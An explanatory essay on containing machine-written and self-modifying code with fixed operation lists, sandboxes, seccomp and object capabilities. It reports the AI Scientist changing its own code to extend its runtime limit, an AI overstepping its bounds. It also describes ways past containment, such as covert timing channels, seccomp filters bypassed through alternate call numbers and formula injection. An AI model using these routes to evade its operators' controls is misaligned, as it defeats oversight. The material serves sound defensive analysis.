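# Whether a fixed set of operations contains what self-modifying, machine-written code can do

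## The terms and the argument for containment

Machine-written code is code produced by a computer system rather than a human programmer. Some of these systems can also edit their own programs. In either case, a computer may run code that no person has read, and that code can delete a file as easily as it can add two numbers. One proposed safeguard is to give the system a short, fixed list of basic operations that excludes any the operators consider dangerous, and let it combine them in any way.

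In *AI Programmer*, Becker and Gottschlich (2017) give the practical reason for containment. Their system evolves programs from eight instructions. They point out that if one instruction could write to disk, an evolved program could overwrite critical system files and disable the machine. With network instructions, it could flood a network with traffic or copy itself to other computers, as a worm does. Humans normally write such programs out of malice, but an automatic search can produce one by accident while optimizing for a higher score.

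### How a learning system comes to write programs

Program synthesis is the automatic writing of programs from examples, tests or a description. Evolutionary search is the older of the two methods that matter here. The computer combines basic steps at random to make a population of programs, runs each one, and scores it by how close its output is to the desired result. Most of the first programs crash or never finish. Programs with better scores have a better chance of becoming parents. A child program copies some of a parent's steps, and a few of those steps change at random (mutation). The computer then runs and scores the children, and the cycle repeats until a program produces the desired result.

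The score has to reward near misses because random programs almost never get the whole answer right. In Becker and Gottschlich's search for a program that prints "Hello World", each of the eleven characters earns up to 256 points for closeness to the correct one, and the search stops when a program scores the full 2,816. The search starts with no information about the task except that score and the set of steps.

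The newer method uses a large language model, a neural network trained on a vast body of text, including program code, to predict what comes next. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one or more AI agents draft code, test it, and revise it in a loop. The model receives the test results as further text and takes them into account in the next draft. This is now ordinary industrial practice. The same paper cites Anthropic's figure that its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production codebase as of May 2026.

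The restriction has to be applied at a different point for each method. An evolutionary search builds programs only from the list of operations it was given, so it never produces a program containing a forbidden one. A language model can write the name of any operation that appeared in its training text, permitted or not, so whatever runs the code must enforce the restriction.

### Operations, interpreters and outside effects

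An operation, or instruction, is one of the basic steps that make up a program, such as adding two numbers, copying a value, or jumping back to an earlier step. The permitted list is the fixed set of operations that a machine-written program may use. One way to enforce this list is to run the program through an interpreter instead of directly on the processor. An interpreter is a program that reads another program and carries out its operations one by one. If the interpreter has no routine for opening a file, a line of code that tries to open one only produces an error message.

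Monty, an experimental interpreter for Python code that language models write, follows this plan. It handles a subset of Python, and code inside it can reach files, the network and the machine's settings only through functions or shared folders supplied by the surrounding application, called the host. When the code calls a host function, the interpreter pauses, the host performs the operation, such as a database query, and the run resumes with the result. The permitted list consists of the subset's built-in operations and the functions that the host adds, which differ from one host to the next.

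Some designers limit the language itself by using a domain-specific language, which has only the operations needed for one kind of task. One for tidying columns of text might offer cutting, joining and changing case, with no way to refer to a file or a network address.

Much of what a program does happens in its own memory and disappears when the run ends. An outside effect is a change beyond that memory, such as writing a file or sending a message. On an ordinary computer, most outside effects pass through system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system. What a program can compute does not determine what it can change outside itself. Becker and Gottschlich's eight-instruction language is Turing complete, meaning that its programs can compute anything that any computer can, given enough time and memory, but only one of its instructions sends output, and that output is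 a single byte.

A sandbox is an environment that limits the outside effects of the code run in it. One definition in *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, describes a controlled environment that keeps potentially malicious software away from all system resources except those it is authorized to use. Sandboxes and permitted lists overlap, and people often combine them, but they apply their limits at different points. The experiments in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), for instance, ran coding agents in isolated containers with no network access and with read-only access to the host's files. Code in such a container can still include a command to contact a web server, but the command fails when it runs. Under a permitted list without network operations, the interpreter has no such command to run.

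Containment means that no program the system can write has an outside effect that its operators have ruled out. This includes programs the system could write but probably never will. Containment also depends on what the operators decide to rule out, so a program that prints an insult breaks containment only if they have ruled out insults.

### Two things that go by the name of self-modification

The phrase "self-modifying" covers two different processes. In the first, a program changes its own instructions while it runs. This is possible because ordinary computers store instructions and data as numbers in the same memory. For example, memory cell 100 might hold the number that encodes "add one". If an earlier step in the program copies the number for "subtract one" into that cell, the program subtracts when it reaches cell 100. According to *Reachability Analysis of Self Modifying Code* (2019),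 the instruction that makes the change is usually "mov", which copies a value from one place to another, so the processor needs no special equipment.

Programmers use it mostly to conceal code. Software firms protect their products with code that unpacks or decrypts itself as it runs, and virus writers do the same to evade detection software. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, says that these techniques change how the code looks to someone inspecting it but not the underlying algorithm. From here on, "self-modifying code" always means this first process.

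In the second process, a self-rewriting system edits its own source code between runs and continues with the edited version. Current examples have a language model at the centre. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides such an agent into the model and a scaffold, which consists of the surrounding prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Several recent systems repeatedly rewrite the software around the model while the model stays fixed, according to *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026).

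In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), a language model writes programs that edit its own weights, the numerical settings that determine its behaviour. This fits neither sense, since the programs change a table of numbers rather than source code. But the editing programs are machine-written code under the kind of restriction at issue. They run in a separate process without network access and reach their tools only through one object that the experimenters supply.

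The two senses raise different questions for a permitted list. A program that rewrites its instructions inside an interpreter still needs the interpreter to read the new ones, but when a system rewrites its source files, those files may include the interpreter and the list. Yampolskiy leaves open whether a self-improving system must be able to modify all of its source code, or whether certain portions, such as its encoded goals and the module that checks changes, must pass unaltered from one generation to the next. He compares such portions to DNA shared by many related species. According to *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming*, a 2009 journal editorial, some level always stays fixed in practice. A system may generate new basic operations for itself, but other programs control how it does so, and this chain of control eventually ends at a level the system can't change. How well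 a permitted list works as a safeguard depends on which level that is.

### The argument in four premises

An early version of the argument comes from artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in computers. Thomas Ray built Tierra, a system in which small self-copying programs mutate and compete for memory and processor time. In *Containment*, part of a proposal for a networked version, he calls Tierra a containment facility. Its programs run only on a virtual computer that nobody has built in hardware, and on any real machine they are "nothing but data". He considers them no more likely to function there than a spreadsheet's contents are to start copying themselves.

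A recent variant concerns self-modifying AI. *AI self modification amplifies risks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes routing every action that affects the world through a fixed control layer that the AI cannot rewrite.

Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. The program can run only the operations on the permitted list.
2. No combination of those operations has an outside effect that the operators have ruled out.
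3. Neither the program nor the system that writes it can change the list or the mechanism that enforces it.
4. Nothing outside gives the program's output powers that the program itself lacked.

Containment follows from premises 1 to 4. Let L be the permitted list of operations and R the set of outside effects that the operators have ruled out. Each run of any program that the system can write is a sequence of operations from L (premise 1). L is still the list that the operators drew up, however long the run lasts and however often the system has rewritten itself (premise 3). No such sequence has an effect in R (premise 2), and nothing that later happens to the output adds one (premise 4). Therefore, no program that the system can write leads to an effect in R.

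The derivation does not mention how capable the system is or what it is trying to achieve, which is a large part of its appeal. *Infinity Machine* (2026) presents a research agent that edits its own surrounding software. The paper calls for exactly this kind of containment, which does not rely on the model's cooperation.

Premises 1 and 3 have long-standing counterparts in computer security. A reference monitor is a mechanism that checks each attempt to use a protected resource. The official US requirement, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, is that the monitor be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test. "Always invoked" corresponds to premise 1 and "tamperproof" to premise 3. The size requirement is there so that people can check whether the other two are met. Premises 2 and 4 have no counterpart among the three requirements, because they concern the combined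 effect of the permitted steps and where the output goes.

An invented case makes it easy to check that the argument needs every premise. A company has a system that writes small programs to summarise sales records. Its list of operations contains arithmetic, comparison, a loop, "read the next record" and "add a line to the report". The operators have ruled out changes to any file other than the report, all network traffic, and anything that stops other software on the machine from working.

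Suppose first that only premise 1 is false. To save effort, the interpreter's programmer passes each sum to a general-purpose command that evaluates any text as Python code. If a program contains a file-deleting command where a sum should be, running it will delete the file. The list is still harmless and unaltered, but the program has run an operation that is not on it.

Suppose instead that the interpreter is sound but premise 2 is false. A program puts "add a line to the report" inside an endless loop. The report grows until the disk is full and other software can no longer save data. Both operations are on the list, and each is harmless alone. Becker and Gottschlich encountered a milder form of this problem in their experiments, where early generations often produced endless loops that could have halted the whole search. Their interpreter therefore stops any program that exceeds a set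 number of instructions, and Monty lets the host set a time limit for the same purpose. These limits restrict how much a program may do with the listed operations without changing the list.

For premise 3, if the permitted list sits in a settings file in the same folder as the source code that the system edits between runs, one edit could add "delete a file" to the list, and the interpreter would then enforce the wrong list. Something similar happened in 2024, when the AI Scientist, an experimental system for automated research, changed its own code to extend its running time, according to Slashdot's *Research AI Model Unexpectedly Modified Its Own Code To Extend Runtime*, which relays a report by Ars Technica. The system altered a time limit rather than a list of operations, but the limit was within its reach in the same way. *Infinity Machine* guards against this by keeping the core code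 and the scoring programs out of the containers in which the agent works.

Premise 4 can fail even when everything inside the interpreter works correctly. For example, the program might add a line beginning with an equals sign to the report. If an employee opens the report in a spreadsheet application, the application treats that line as a formula. Some formulas fetch data from a web address, so this can send network traffic out of the company even though the program only added text. Programs can also leave the interpreter by design. Becker and Gottschlich's system includes a compiler that turns evolved programs into ordinary executable files, which run without the interpreter and therefore without its instruction limit, unless the compiler builds one in.

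Language-model agents normally work through this kind of hand-over. According to Talk Python, a programming podcast, a model that "calls a tool" only returns structured data, and the host application reads it and carries out the action. The model's output is text, and the program that receives it determines whether a file is read or an outside service is contacted.

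## How few instructions are enough to compute anything

Limiting programs to a short list of operations rarely keeps them simple. One well-chosen operation can be enough to compute anything that any computer can, so the length of a permitted list is a poor guide to what programs can compute with it.

The standard of comparison is the Turing machine, an imaginary computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape of cells, each holding one symbol, and it works on one cell at a time. At any moment it is in one of a fixed number of states. A table of rules lists combinations of state and symbol and gives, for each one, the symbol to write, the direction to move (one cell left or right) and the next state. The machine halts when the table has no rule for its current state and symbol. Nobody has found a step-by-step calculation that Turing machines cannot do.

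A language is Turing complete if its programs can simulate every Turing machine. Real computers have finite memory, so none fully qualifies, but people ignore that limit when they call a language Turing complete. The term does not cover a program's effects on the outside world.

### Computing with one instruction

Most desktop computers and servers use the x86 instruction set, which contains hundreds of instructions. Dolan's *mov is Turing-complete* proved that one of them, mov, is enough to compute anything if the program ends with a single jump. Mov can put a constant into a register (a small storage slot in the processor), copy memory into a register, or copy a register into memory. It does not itself compare two values or choose what to do next, though a Turing machine does both at every step.

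Dolan gets a comparison out of the fact that a new value in memory replaces the old one. To test whether two addresses, x and y, are the same:

1. Write 0 at address x.
2. Write 1 at address y.
3. Read address x.

If x and y are both 200, the 1 replaces the 0, so the last step reads 1. If x is 200 and y is 300, the 1 goes to address 300, so the last step reads 0. Dolan gives each tape symbol its own address, so this test also shows whether two symbols match.

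The result of the test can then select between two values. The program stores the values at addresses n and n + 1, then reads the value at address n plus the test result. A result of 0 fetches the first value and a result of 1 fetches the second. Dolan's program carries out the same instructions every time and uses the selection to determine which values it keeps, whereas an ordinary program would branch to one set of instructions or another.

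This is enough to run a Turing machine. Each pass through the program tests one rule from the table. If the rule's symbol matches the one on the tape, the program writes the new symbol, moves along the tape and fetches the rules for the next state. If the symbols differ, the same instructions put the old symbol back, leave the position unchanged and fetch the next rule to test. The jump then starts another pass. Without the jump, the program would always stop after a fixed number of steps, even if the calculation needed more. To halt, the program selects the invalid address 0 and tries to read from it, which crashes the program.

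If operators removed comparison and branching from a list of instructions but left mov and a jump, a program could still rebuild the removed operations.

Dolan credits another one-instruction computer to Farhad Mavaddat and Behrooz Parhami. Its instruction, usually written subleq, takes three addresses, a, b and c. It subtracts the number at a from the number at b, stores the result at b, and jumps to c if the result is zero or less. Otherwise the computer continues with the next instruction.

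Addition takes three subtractions. Suppose a holds 2, b holds 3 and a spare cell z holds 0. Subtracting a from z leaves −2 in z. Subtracting z from b leaves 3 − (−2) = 5 in b, which is the sum. Subtracting z from itself resets it to 0. In all three instructions, the jump address is that of the next instruction, so the jump makes no difference.

*Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) builds a subleq computer, with 256 one-byte memory cells, inside a neural network. Some of its memory addresses belong to an input tape and an output device, so the same subtraction instruction may only change a stored number or also affect a device, depending on the address.

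Domas showed in *X86 is Turing-Complete without Data Fetches* that x86 programs can compute anything even without reading data from memory. He turns each memory cell into a short piece of code, such as "put 5 in the register, then jump back". To get a cell's value, the program jumps to it, and the processor picks up the 5 as part of an instruction. To store a 7, the program overwrites the 5 in that instruction, so the code is self-modifying. Dolan had ruled out self-modifying code for his own proof because he considered it cheating. Domas tested his method by writing an interpreter for Brainfuck, a language with eight instructions. The interpreter reads data only during input and output, when Linux takes over.

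### AI Programmer

Becker and Gottschlich's AI Programmer also evolves programs in Brainfuck. According to Hackaday's *Genetic algorithms become programmers themselves* (2013), Kory Becker first tried to evolve programs in BASIC, C and other human-readable languages. Those programs nearly worked, but the languages limited what the search could produce. He briefly tried assembly language, then chose Brainfuck.

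A Brainfuck program works on a row of memory cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255, and a pointer marks the current cell.

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| `>` | Move the pointer one cell to the right |
| `<` | Move the pointer one cell to the left |
| `+` | Add 1 to the current cell |
| `-` | Subtract 1 from the current cell |
| `.` | Output the current cell |
| `,` | Read one byte of input into the current cell |
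| `[` | If the current cell is 0, jump past the matching `]` |
| `]` | If the current cell is not 0, jump back to the matching `[` |

Becker and Gottschlich represent a program as a list of numbers between 0 and 1. Each instruction corresponds to one eighth of that range, so a number up to 0.125 means `>`, one between 0.125 and 0.25 means `<`, and so on. Any such list therefore translates into a sequence of permitted instructions, and in a random list all eight are equally likely. Mutation changes individual numbers in the list.

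The user sets the interpreter's step limit. The search can also take points from a program that exceeds it, which makes later generations less likely to inherit the endless loop. If a program crashes, its earlier output still counts. The program that printed "hi" then printed random characters and ended in mismatched brackets, but it had already produced the right text.

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Write Self-Modifying and Improving Programs* (Becker, 2017), an early draft, calls this system "self-modifying". The evolved programs are not self-modifying in the sense used here, because their instructions can change only the memory cells, not the program itself. Only the evolutionary search changes their code, and it does so between runs. The search does not edit its own source code.

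The experiments ran on one quad-core desktop processor. These are some of the results:

| Program | Generations | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Print "hi" | 5,700 | 52 |
| Print "hello world" | 580,900 | 7,702 |
| Print "I love all humans" | 6,057,200 | 36,000 |
| Add two numbers | 92,400 | 2,698 |
| Subtract | 177,900 | 4,305 |
| Reverse a string | 2,600 | 49 |
| Respond to a menu choice | 46,200 | 8,313 |

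The search took less time to find a program that reverses any string than one that prints "hi". Reversal suits the language because a program can read the characters into successive cells and print them on the way back. A program that prints a fixed phrase has to build up the code number of every letter.

The menu program prints "hi", "z" or "bye", depending on whether the user enters 1, 2 or 3. Matching the output was not enough to guide the search, so Becker and Gottschlich also rewarded programs for using more memory cells and penalised them for reusing the same print instruction. The resulting program had 650 instructions, some of them unnecessary. They report 446,200 generations in the text but 46,200 in the results table, so one figure is probably a misprint.

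The evolved addition program has 13 instructions:

`,>,-[-<+>]<+.`

With inputs 2 and 3, it runs as follows:

| Instructions | What happens | First cell | Second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| `,` | Read 2 | 2 | 0 |
| `>,` | Move right and read 3 | 2 | 3 |
| `-` | Subtract 1 | 2 | 2 |
| `[-<+>]`, first pass | Move 1 from the second cell to the first | 3 | 1 |
| `[-<+>]`, second pass | Move another 1 | 4 | 0 |
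| `<+` | Move left and add 1 | 5 | 0 |
| `.` | Output 5 | 5 | 0 |

The loop moves the second number into the first, one unit at a time, until nothing is left. A human programmer would probably leave out the subtraction before the loop and the addition after it, since they cancel out. The search kept both because its score rewarded correct sums but not tidiness.

### What a short list saves

With eight instructions to choose from, there are 8^13, or about 5.5 × 10^11, possible programs 13 instructions long. With 64, there are 64^13, or about 3 × 10^23. A computer that tested a million programs per second would get through the first set in just over six days and the second in nearly ten billion years. Evolutionary search tests only a tiny fraction of the candidates, but the space it has to search is just as large.

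The comparison assumes that the program has 13 instructions either way. If one of the 64 instructions were "add", the program would need only four: read, read, add, output. There are about 17 million programs of that length, which the same computer could test in 17 seconds. A longer list of instructions gives more choices at each position, but it can also make the program shorter.

Becker and Gottschlich extended their list partly for this reason. They noticed that searches took much longer as the target output grew. Some of the new instructions set a cell directly to a multiple of 16, so a program no longer needs dozens of `+` instructions to reach the code for a letter. Others let a program call functions. With the extended set, the search took about six hours to find a program that continues the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The program stops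 at 233 because the next number, 377, does not fit into a byte.

*Loom* (2026) describes a neural network that executes 22 kinds of instruction. Adding one kind, which writes to a memory address that the program has calculated, shortened a Sudoku solver from 1,085 instructions to 284.

Instructions like these save time but don't expand what programs can compute, because the original eight were already Turing complete. Becker and Gottschlich also extended the list because they wanted programs with "more interesting features, such as file I/O and networking capabilities", but the additions they describe include no file or network instruction. Such an instruction would have let programs act on files or a network, which no combination of the original eight could do.

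Brainfuck appealed to later researchers as much for its grammar as for its size. In most languages, a random string of characters is not a valid program, so a learning system that starts from nothing gets no useful feedback. In Brainfuck, the only syntax error is an unmatched bracket. *Neural Program Synthesis with Priority Queue Training* (2018), which trained a neural network to write Brainfuck, eliminated that error by having the interpreter ignore unmatched brackets. *BF++* (2021) extended the language for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) used an evolutionary search to produce Brainfuck programs without the input instruction as training data.

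Language models, which learn mostly from existing code, have great difficulty writing Brainfuck. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 programming problems in several languages. The best models solved all 80 in Python, but the best result in Brainfuck was 6.2%, from GPT-5.4 with up to five attempts and error messages after each failure. Sharma and Chopra attribute most of the gap to unfamiliarity, since GitHub, the main public code-sharing site, has roughly 340 times as many projects tagged Python as Brainfuck.

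*ISA-Bench* (Pola, Majumdar and Balasubramanian, 2026) reports similar difficulties with subleq. It tested 14 modest-sized models with public weights on 31 tasks. The best model solved 13 and the next best solved four. In 89% of first attempts, the code did not follow the language's format.

Neither result shows that an awkward language dependably limits what a model can compute. The best subleq model solved only two tasks at the first attempt, but it solved the other 11 after seeing what had gone wrong. A model can also avoid the difficulty by writing in a familiar language and having a compiler translate the code. *BF++* notes that a compiler from Java or Python to Brainfuck is relatively easy to build, and *Loom* includes one that translates part of C into its own instructions.

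### Languages that are weaker by design

Every Turing-complete language has programs that never halt, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. Rice's theorem extends this result to almost any question about what a program computes. AI Programmer handles endless loops at run time by limiting the number of steps a program can take. A language designer can instead leave out the features that make such loops possible.

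Meyer and Ritchie, in *The complexity of loop programs*, described such a language in 1967. Its programs work on whole numbers of any size, which they keep in registers, and it has five kinds of instruction:

- `X = Y` copies one register into another.
- `X = X + 1` adds 1.
- `X = 0` resets a register.
- `LOOP X` repeats the instructions that follow as many times as the number in X.
- `END` marks where the repeated part stops.

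The computer fixes the number of repetitions when the loop begins, and later changes to X do not affect it. If X starts at 5, the program `LOOP X`, `X = X + 1`, `END` runs its loop five times and leaves 10 in X. If the computer instead checked X again after each pass, the loop would never end. The computer also fixes the count for each nested loop when that loop begins, so every program halts, whatever its input.

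These programs can add, multiply, raise numbers to powers and find the hundredth prime. Meyer and Ritchie prove that these programs compute exactly the primitive recursive functions, which include nearly all the arithmetic people use in practice.

To find a function outside the class, it helps to look at how quickly results can grow as a program nests loops more deeply. Meyer and Ritchie define a series of functions for this. The first two that matter are f₁(x) = 2x and f₂(x) = 2^x. Each function applies the previous one x times, starting from 1, so f₃(x) is a tower of x twos, each the exponent of the one below. f₃(4) is 65,536, and f₃(5) is 2^65,536, a number with nearly 20,000 digits. A program with k instructions and loops nested n deep never runs longer than fₙ applied k times to its largest input.

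If the input also chooses the function, the result for x is fₓ(x). A computer can calculate this step by step, and the calculation always ends. But each loop program has a fixed nesting depth, and for large enough x, fₓ(x) is larger than the program's result for x, so no loop program computes it. Loop programs can't compute Ackermann's function, the textbook example, for the same reason.

This growth also means that a guarantee of halting can be of little practical use. Meyer and Ritchie remark that a program whose running time is of the order of f₇ might as well contain an infinite loop. For any input above two, it would still be running at the end of the Milky Way's lifetime. Operators who let a system write loop programs would still need to set a time limit.

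Turner (1995), in *Elementary Strong Functional Programming*, proposed a richer language with the same guarantee. The approach is now usually called total functional programming, after Turner's later paper *Total Functional Programming*. In functional programming, a program is a set of equations that define functions, and repetition comes from functions that call themselves. Turner lets a function call itself only on a part of its input. A function that adds up a list, for instance, may call itself on the list without its first item. The input shrinks with every call, so the calls must end. Every basic operation must also return an answer, so Turner defines 0 divided by 0 as 0. A further rule excludes data types that would allow endless computation again.

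Unlike loop programs, Turner's language can compute Ackermann's function, because its functions can take other functions as input. It can express every function that ordinary (first-order) logic can prove to halt on all inputs. He estimates that about 80% of the algorithms people ordinarily write already obey his rules. Many others need only a small change, though he found no natural way to write Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor. As a last resort, a programmer who can calculate an upper limit on an algorithm's steps can add a counter that starts at that limit and goes down by one with each call. This counter is much like AI Programmer's step limit, but it is part of the program and always starts high enough for the calculation to finish.

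Some programs, such as operating systems, are supposed to run indefinitely. Turner handles them with a separate kind of data for endless sequences, such as a stream of requests and replies. The stream need not end, but the program must produce each item in a finite time.

No such language can express its own interpreter. Suppose one could, and let run(p, x) be the result of running program number p on input x. The language could then also express the program D(x) = run(x, x) + 1. Let d be D's number. Then D(d) = run(d, d) + 1. But run(d, d) is D(d), so D(d) would have to equal itself plus one, which is impossible. A Turing-complete language avoids the contradiction because D(d) never halts and so has no value.

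Turner doubts that this is much of a loss, because a stronger language can supply the interpreter and the theorem doesn't prevent a language of this kind from expressing its own compiler. The theorem does mean that an interpreter enforcing a permitted list has to use operations or forms of repetition that the programs it runs lack.

*Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) applies a similar restriction to the theory of AI. Marcus Hutter defined an ideal agent that predicts its surroundings by considering every program a Turing machine could run. Because some of those programs never halt, no computer can complete the agent's calculations. Hibbard's agent considers only programs in which the number of repetitions is set before each loop begins, no function calls itself, and the amount of memory used is known before the program starts. This makes the calculations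 finite, although Hibbard concedes that they could still require "impossibly great computing resources".

Turner describes the choice between the two kinds of language as one between "security" and "universality". By security he means only that every program halts. A language that met all his conditions but had a "delete file" operation would still let a program delete every file on the machine.

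## What a program can reach outside itself

A program's authority is the set of outside effects that it can cause. It is separate from computing power, and four languages show the possible combinations:

| Language | Computing power | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| A Turing-complete language whose only outlet is a byte of text | Full | Sends text to whoever reads the output |
| A language with one operation, "delete file n", and no loops | Almost none | Can delete every file on the disk |
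| Ordinary Python with full system access | Full | Whatever the user's account allows |
| FlashFill's string language | Slight | Supplies the text for one spreadsheet cell |

A program in the first language could play chess or factor large numbers, but its only effect outside its own memory would be the characters it outputs. The second language can't add 1 and 1, but a program in it is a list such as "delete file 7, delete file 12", and with one line per file it could empty a disk. A reader can tell from the text which files such a program will delete. That isn't always possible with a Python program, which can work out a file's name as it runs.

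Premise 2 is about authority, since it excludes the effects that the operators have ruled out. Computing power matters less directly. It lets a program make better use of the same access, for instance by picking out the most valuable files to delete.

### FlashFill

*Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes a tool that writes small text-processing programs. The user types the desired result for a row or two, and the tool finds programs that produce those results and uses them to fill in the other rows. Microsoft released it as Flash Fill in Excel 2013, which Gulwani, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call a first mass-market product of its kind.

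The language has six main operations:

| Operation | Effect |
|---|---|
| `SubStr` | Copy the part of an input text between two positions |
| `ConstStr` | Supply a fixed piece of text |
| `Concatenate` | Join pieces of text together |
| `Loop` | Repeat an expression with a counter of 1, 2, 3 and so on, join the results, and stop when there is no result |
| `Match` | Test whether an input contains a pattern at least a given number of times |
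| `Switch` | Choose between expressions according to such tests |

In Gulwani's grocery list example, a single `SubStr` turns "BTR KRNL WK CORN 15Z" into "15Z" by copying everything from the first number to the end. A `Loop` abbreviates "International Business Machines" to "IBM" by copying each capital letter in order until none are left.

These programs have no memory cells to write to, and the loop counter only picks out positions in the text. They can't add two numbers or find the day of the week for a date. Gulwani kept the language small to make the search fast. The tool took less than a tenth of a second on average across more than 100 test problems.

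A FlashFill program receives the text from one row's input cells and returns one piece of text. The Excel add-in, which is ordinary software with much wider access, puts that text into a cell. The language has no way to refer to a file or a web address. A bad program can therefore fill a column with wrong text, which will be saved if the user saves the spreadsheet, but it can't damage any other file.

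Examples can easily produce a program that would fill a column with wrong values. Gulwani's colleague Ben Zorn wanted to count visits to web pages in a "pictures" folder. His examples copied the number of visits for those pages and put 0 for the rest. The tool got his data right with a program that tested whether an address had at least six slashes, rather than whether it contained the word "pictures". In his data, this was true of all the picture pages and no others. But an address such as `/um/people/sumitg/pubs/2010/talk.pdf` also has six slashes, so the same program would count visits to that page too. The add-in highlights a cell when the programs that fit the examples give different answers, so the user gets no warning if they all give the same wrong answer.

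### Lists of system calls

Most machine-written code is in general-purpose languages, so operators have to limit its authority while it runs. On Linux, they can restrict its system calls. A program doesn't need a system call to do arithmetic or change memory it already has, so this restriction reduces its authority without reducing its computing power.

The shortest such list belongs to the strict mode of seccomp, a Linux security feature. According to Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)*, this mode permits four calls: read, write, exit, and a return from handling a signal (a notification from the operating system). Any other call ends the program. The mode is meant for number-crunching applications that run untrusted code.

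The read and write calls work only on files and connections that are already open. A program in strict mode can't open new ones, so it can use only those the host opened beforehand. If the host opened only a channel back to itself, the program can't send data anywhere else. If the host also left a network connection open, the program can write to that too, while still limited to the same four calls.

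Programmers often stop a slow program with an alarm signal, but a program in strict mode can block that signal with `sigreturn`, the fourth call it is allowed. To enforce a time limit, operators need a signal that no program can block, or a hard limit on processor time.

Seccomp also has a filter mode, in which operators write their own list. For each system call, the filter receives the call's number and up to six numerical arguments, and it allows or refuses the call. The Linux man-pages strongly recommend listing the permitted calls instead of the forbidden ones. A list of forbidden calls goes out of date whenever Linux adds a dangerous call. On common 64-bit processors, the same call can also have two numbers, and a program can easily bypass a filter that forbids only one of them.

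In practice, permitted lists are much longer than four calls. *Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a sandbox named Judge that runs solutions to programming-contest problems, including solutions written by language models. Judge permits 78 system calls for C and C++ and 312 for Python, and it stops any program that makes a call not on its list. Linux has fewer than 400 system calls on an ordinary PC, so the Python list includes most of them. Fu and colleagues lengthened that list because the Python interpreter makes system calls of its own. Every Python program runs under the same list, even one that only adds two numbers.

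Judge combines the list with other limits. It runs each program from an unprivileged account, cuts off the network, and makes everything except the working folder read-only. It also limits time and memory and caps each file at 64 megabytes. The write call is on the list, but these limits determine where and how much a program can write.

### Code that can use only what it receives

A list of system calls is a poor way to control which files a program can open. The program stores a file's name in its own memory, and a seccomp filter receives only the address of that name, so it can't check which file the call would open.

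Object capabilities give finer control. *Robust Composition* (Miller 2006) describes a model in which a program consists of objects, each with its own code and data, that can affect each other only by sending messages along references. A reference identifies an object and gives permission to use it, and a program can't make one out of a number or a name. A program in the "delete file n" language can delete file 12 if it contains the number 12, but in Miller's model that number is data, which "provides only information, not access".

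An object can come to hold a reference in four ways:

- It held the reference when the system started.
- It created the object that the reference points to.
- Its own creator gave it the reference.
- Another object that already held the reference sent it in a message.

Suppose the host starts a program with only a reference to a report object, which itself holds no references. The program can create more objects and send them messages, but none of them can get a reference to the customer database, because no object in the group has one to pass on. This holds however long the program runs and whatever it computes, provided the interpreter enforces the rules correctly.

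Many ordinary languages break these rules. Miller calls a name in a program "magic" if the system connects it to something powerful, regardless of what the program's creator supplied. Java has such names for some of its system classes, so he does not count it as an object-capability language. C++ also breaks the rules, because a program can turn a number into a memory address and use whatever is there.

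Miller also distinguishes permission, which is direct access, from authority, which includes effects a program causes through others. In his example, Alice has permission to write to the password file, while Bob has permission only to send messages to Alice. If Alice writes whatever Bob asks her to, Bob has the authority to change the file, though a check of his permissions would not reveal it.

To find Bob's exact authority, an analyst would have to predict what every program between him and the file will do, which is generally not feasible. Miller describes a cautious alternative in which the analyst assumes that each program might do anything it has permission to do. If Bob still can't reach the file on that assumption, he can't reach it at all. But this method also rejects safe arrangements, such as one in which Alice refuses every request to write.

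Premise 4 means, in effect, that the machine-written program has no Alice. Operators can sometimes arrange this with a forwarder, an object that passes on some messages and refuses others. For example, the sales-report program could send its lines through a forwarder that refuses any line beginning with an equals sign, so that a spreadsheet never treats such a line as a formula.

### Leaks through permitted operations

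Output can also do harm by revealing secrets. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program, the "service", on private data. The confinement problem is how to stop the service from passing that data to the service's owner. This is narrower than containment, but it shows how many ways a program can reach outside itself.

Lampson sorts the ways a program can leak information into three groups. Storage channels are files and other stored data that the program's owner can read. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as a bill for its service. Covert channels are features of the system that nobody intended for communication.

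A service can hide information in the amount it bills. If bills are in whole dollars from 0 to 1,023, there are 1,024 possible amounts, so one bill can carry 10 bits. Lampson estimates that a suitably restricted bill could still carry a few bits to tens of bits.

A program can sometimes send messages with only permission to read files. Lampson credits one example to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories. It works on systems that don't let one program write to a file while another is reading it. A service opens a file for reading to signal 1 and closes it to signal 0. Its owner's program tries to open the same file for writing, and a refusal means 1. The programs use two more files to coordinate when the next bit is ready. The service can send any amount of data this way without writing anything.

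A service can send information through a covert channel by varying how much it calculates and how much it uses the disk. This changes how fast other programs run, and one of them can measure the difference. The signal may be slow and noisy, but a suitable encoding makes it reliable.

A program whose only output is a single byte can also convey information through its running time. The byte carries 8 bits. If the program can run for up to 60 seconds and an observer times it to the nearest second, the 60 possible finishing times add nearly 6 bits. A program in any Turing-complete language can control its running time, so removing the language's output instruction would not close this channel.

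Total isolation would solve the confinement problem, but Lampson calls it "quite impractical" because a service could not call any other program, including the operating system. He proposes that the customer decide in advance what goes into each legitimate and covert channel, and that the operating system enforce this. In the timing example, the host could release every answer after exactly 60 seconds, even if the program finished in one second. That closes the channel but makes every run take a minute. A faster option is to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

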